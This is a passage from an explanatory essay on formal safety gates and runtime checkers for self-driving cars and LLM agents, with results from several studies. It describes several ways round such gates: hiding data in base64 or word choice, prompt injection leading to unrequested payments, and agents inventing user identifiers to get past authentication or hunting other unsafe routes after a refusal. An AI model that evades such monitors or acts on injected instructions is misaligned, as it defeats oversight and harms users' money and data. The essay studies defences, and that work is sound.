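One reader replied that the gate would fail because any rules strict enough for someone to prove that the allowed actions were safe would also keep the car from driving well.

Manheim agreed that this is the hardest part but thought it solvable, at least for RSS. The rule for changing lanes is essentially a distance formula, and right of way is simple once the car has recognised the situation. Otherwise, the gate mostly has to limit speed. The hardest rule, which requires the car to prevent any crash it can, isn't needed to guarantee that the car doesn't cause one. Evidence from driving partly supports each side. Pek and Althoff's checker rarely rejected a human driver's choices, but researchers have proved rules for only some traffic situations.

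Another reader doubted that a gate could work for chatbots. A user can get a model to answer in base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits, so the gate would have to understand every code the model knows. Manheim answered that the gate could reject whatever it can't read. But readable text can carry a hidden message in its choice of words. One participant guessed that a practical gate might limit such leaks to about one bit per sentence. That would prevent a model from leaking a gigabyte of data, but a thousand sentences could still leak a thousand bits, which is more than enough for a password.

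### Files and payments compared with traffic

RSS relies on four things that other tasks may lack: known physics, a short list of actions, a fallback that is nearly always available, and agreed rules of conduct. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) has some of these.

The immediate effects of an action are better known for an agent that edits files or pays bills than for one that drives. Deleting a file removes exactly that file, and a checker can read an account balance from the bank's records, whereas a checker in a car has to rely on estimates from camera images. The later effects are much harder to predict. For example, no equation gives the chance that another program needs the deleted file.

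A car's planner can only steer, accelerate and brake, and a payment is little more than a recipient, an amount and a date. But an agent that edits files may also write a script and ask to run it, and that single action could do anything a computer can do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checker can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For example, a program might test even numbers greater than 2 in turn and do something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker would have to prove the conjecture before approving the program.

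This theorem applies to judging a whole program before it runs. A checker can instead let the program run and block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it, so the theorem limits the design less than it seems to. Programs that are hard to judge in advance also rarely arise by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and a trial run of 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those that could be classified. An attacker, however, could write a program that waits longer before attempting the operation.

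Refusing a tool call is even simpler than braking. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a checker that allows a call only if the agent's history would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If the model can't produce a compliant call within a set number of tries, the system issues an error message that changes nothing. The proof is essentially the same as for cars, except that the fallback is to do nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent withdraws money from one account and the checker blocks the deposit into another, the money is in neither account. The checker has to check before the withdrawal whether the agent will be able to finish the transfer, just as the checker for an insulin pump has to account for the later effects of a dose.

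Banks and airlines have written policies that can take the place of traffic law, but there is no general agreement about which files an agent may delete. RSS can also assume that other drivers mostly keep within reasonable limits, while a proof about an agent can't assume this of attackers. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read.

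### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. RSS fits this pattern, with the equations of motion and the limits on other drivers as its world model. For other systems, the specification might cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, an example Ammann gives in *Safeguarded AI*.

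Ammann directs the UK programme that set out to build this. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, published the original plan in early 2024. The plan aimed to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers.

The programme's plans have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes that he cancelled the strand to develop specialised AI models because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved £18 million from that strand to software tools and dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. In May 2026 Ammann replaced the gatekeeper aim with a broader one of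 making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now has £59 million for tools that let AI agents write models and proofs, and for testing those tools in cybersecurity. Eight security projects share £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting Android code. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The change was not due to a technical failure of gatekeepers, but ARIA has for now given up the demonstrations that would have tested them outside software. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later. She describes one arrangement with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which is the Simplex architecture of the 1990s.

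The most common criticism concerns the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this research as a priority but notes that sound mathematical models of the physical world remain hard to build. In the dispute over RSS and pedestrians, a critic argued that proofs about a simplified world are the easy part, and that the main question is whether they hold in the real one.

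Manheim replies by proposing rules that need less modelling. Proving that a chatbot's answer could never help anyone make a biological weapon would require a model of the human body and its response to an unknown pathogen, which he considers effectively impossible. A gate could instead follow the law against assisting such an attack and refuse anything doubtful, though many of its refusals would be unnecessary. This avoids the missing model, but someone still has to turn "assisting" into a formal rule, and accepting many refusals concedes half of the original objection. Ammann proposes models that represent their own uncertainty, plus a monitor that checks whether new observations still fit the model. Her approach helps if the model's errors become visible in time.

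### Rules for tool calls

Customer-service agents are a good place to test the objection, because their employers already have written policies. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, wrote such policies as formulas in first-order logic about the history of an agent's tool calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't flown any part of it:

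∀c: Cancel. ∃e: CheckNotFlown. e ≺ c ∧ e.reservation = c.reservation ∧ e.result = true.

In words, every cancellation c must follow a check e on the same reservation, and the result of that check must be "true". Other formulas trace where data came from, so that an agent can't invent the amount of a refund. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks.

The agent first writes a plan, and an automatic verifier tests it against the rules. A monitor then checks every call as the agent makes it. The results for the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, were as follows.

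| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria or any violation | Completed with Soteria | Violations without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | 11 and 0 |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 17 and 0 |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 34 and 0 |

In the airline and retail tasks, the agent completed more work with the checker than without it. Much of this gain comes from the plan, which also shows the agent what to do after a refusal. With a smaller model on the airline tasks, verified plans alone raised the share completed without violations from 34 to 50 percent, and adding the monitor raised it to 60 percent. In the file tasks, the agent completed 13 without the checker and 8 with it, but it had broken a rule in 8 of those 13. How much useful work was lost depends on how much those rules matter. One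 requires the agent to read each file back after writing it.

The zeros in the last column show that the software works, but not that the rules are right, because a violation is a call that breaks a formal rule and the monitor blocks every such call. He and colleagues corrected errors in some rules and added missing ones while auditing their results.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that their checker applies the policies' logic correctly. Across five small models, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls in customer-service tasks, and guarded agents made none. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent with the checker, which may be chance. They also had a language model judge each run against the original written policy, a test that doesn't rely on the formal rules.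 It flagged 9.7 percent of runs without the checker and 6.5 percent with it. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements that nobody had formalised.

The same checker prevented far more useful work in a second test, where it let agents read records but not change them. It cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the checker blocked nearly all attacks and barely reduced task completion. A crude rule is therefore good enough when the job doesn't require the forbidden actions.

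### A payment rule that fails both ways

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into rules. Each rule names some tools and a condition from a fixed list. It either forbids calling the tools when the condition is true or requires the condition to be true before the call. The checker takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so injecting a note that the user has approved a transfer has no effect.

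In a simulated bank, the main rule allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. With this rule and two others, the success rate of attacks fell from 46.5 percent to zero in 288 attacked runs. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8 percent of its work with the rules, compared with 79.2 percent without them. The difference could be due to chance because there were only 16 different tasks.

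The objection to Manheim was that a gate would be either too strict or too loose, and this rule is both. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the checker blocks the payment because the recipient's account number appears only in the file. Yet in 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the hidden instructions by paying someone the user had paid before, and the checker allowed it. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one task, the agent sent four payments of $10,000 when the user had only asked a question.

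Tightening a rule can make a system much less useful. In a set of workplace-chat tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced one condition with a broader one. The number of attacks that got through fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

### What a machine can decide

The bank's checker can determine with certainty whether a payee appears in the transaction history, but not whether the user wanted this payment. Many rules for agents likewise have one part that a checker can verify and another that it can't.

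| A machine can decide from records | Someone must judge the meaning |
|---|---|
| Has the user paid this person before? | Did the user want this payment? |
| Did the user approve this exact order on a confirmation screen? | Does "fine, go ahead" in a chat cover this order? |
| Did the agent read the file before changing it? | Is the new text correct? |
| Is the file in a folder the agent may change? | Does anyone still need the file? |

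Questions in the left column resemble the distances in RSS, and researchers can prove that a checker answers them correctly. But whoever writes the rules still has to interpret what the policy means. One airline policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified. In *NOMOS*, this became a rule against using the flight-update tool on such bookings. But agents also use that tool to upgrade the cabin, which the policy allows, so the checker refused legitimate upgrades.

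Simple automatic checks can find rules that could never work, such as one that blocks every tool, including the login tools, until the user has logged in. Without such checks, 8 of 14 airline rules in one test were unusable. The checks can't establish that a working rule matches the policy's meaning.

Blocking bad tool calls also does not ensure a good result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents make up user identifiers to get past authentication and look for other unsafe routes after a refusal. Some harm lies in the agent's written answer and involves no tool call. In the customer-service and travel tasks of Sankar and colleagues, attacks of this kind still succeeded 30.2 percent of the time with the checker, compared with 41.0 percent without it.

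*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups named "active", takes this to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent had permission and the command was valid, so a rule about permissions would have allowed it. He and Yu instead have a panel of different language models judge each proposed change. In simulated cases, the panel approved 0.3 percent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 percent for a single model. These figures leave out ambiguous cases, which are the hardest to judge. The panel also cannot prove that a change is safe, because models trained on similar data may all misread the folder's name.

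A formal rule could still limit the damage from such a mistake. For example, the system could keep every deleted file for 30 days before erasing it. A machine can enforce that rule without knowing what the files are for, and the agent's owner could restore files that were wrongly deleted, much as a car's brakes provide a fallback when a driving decision is wrong.
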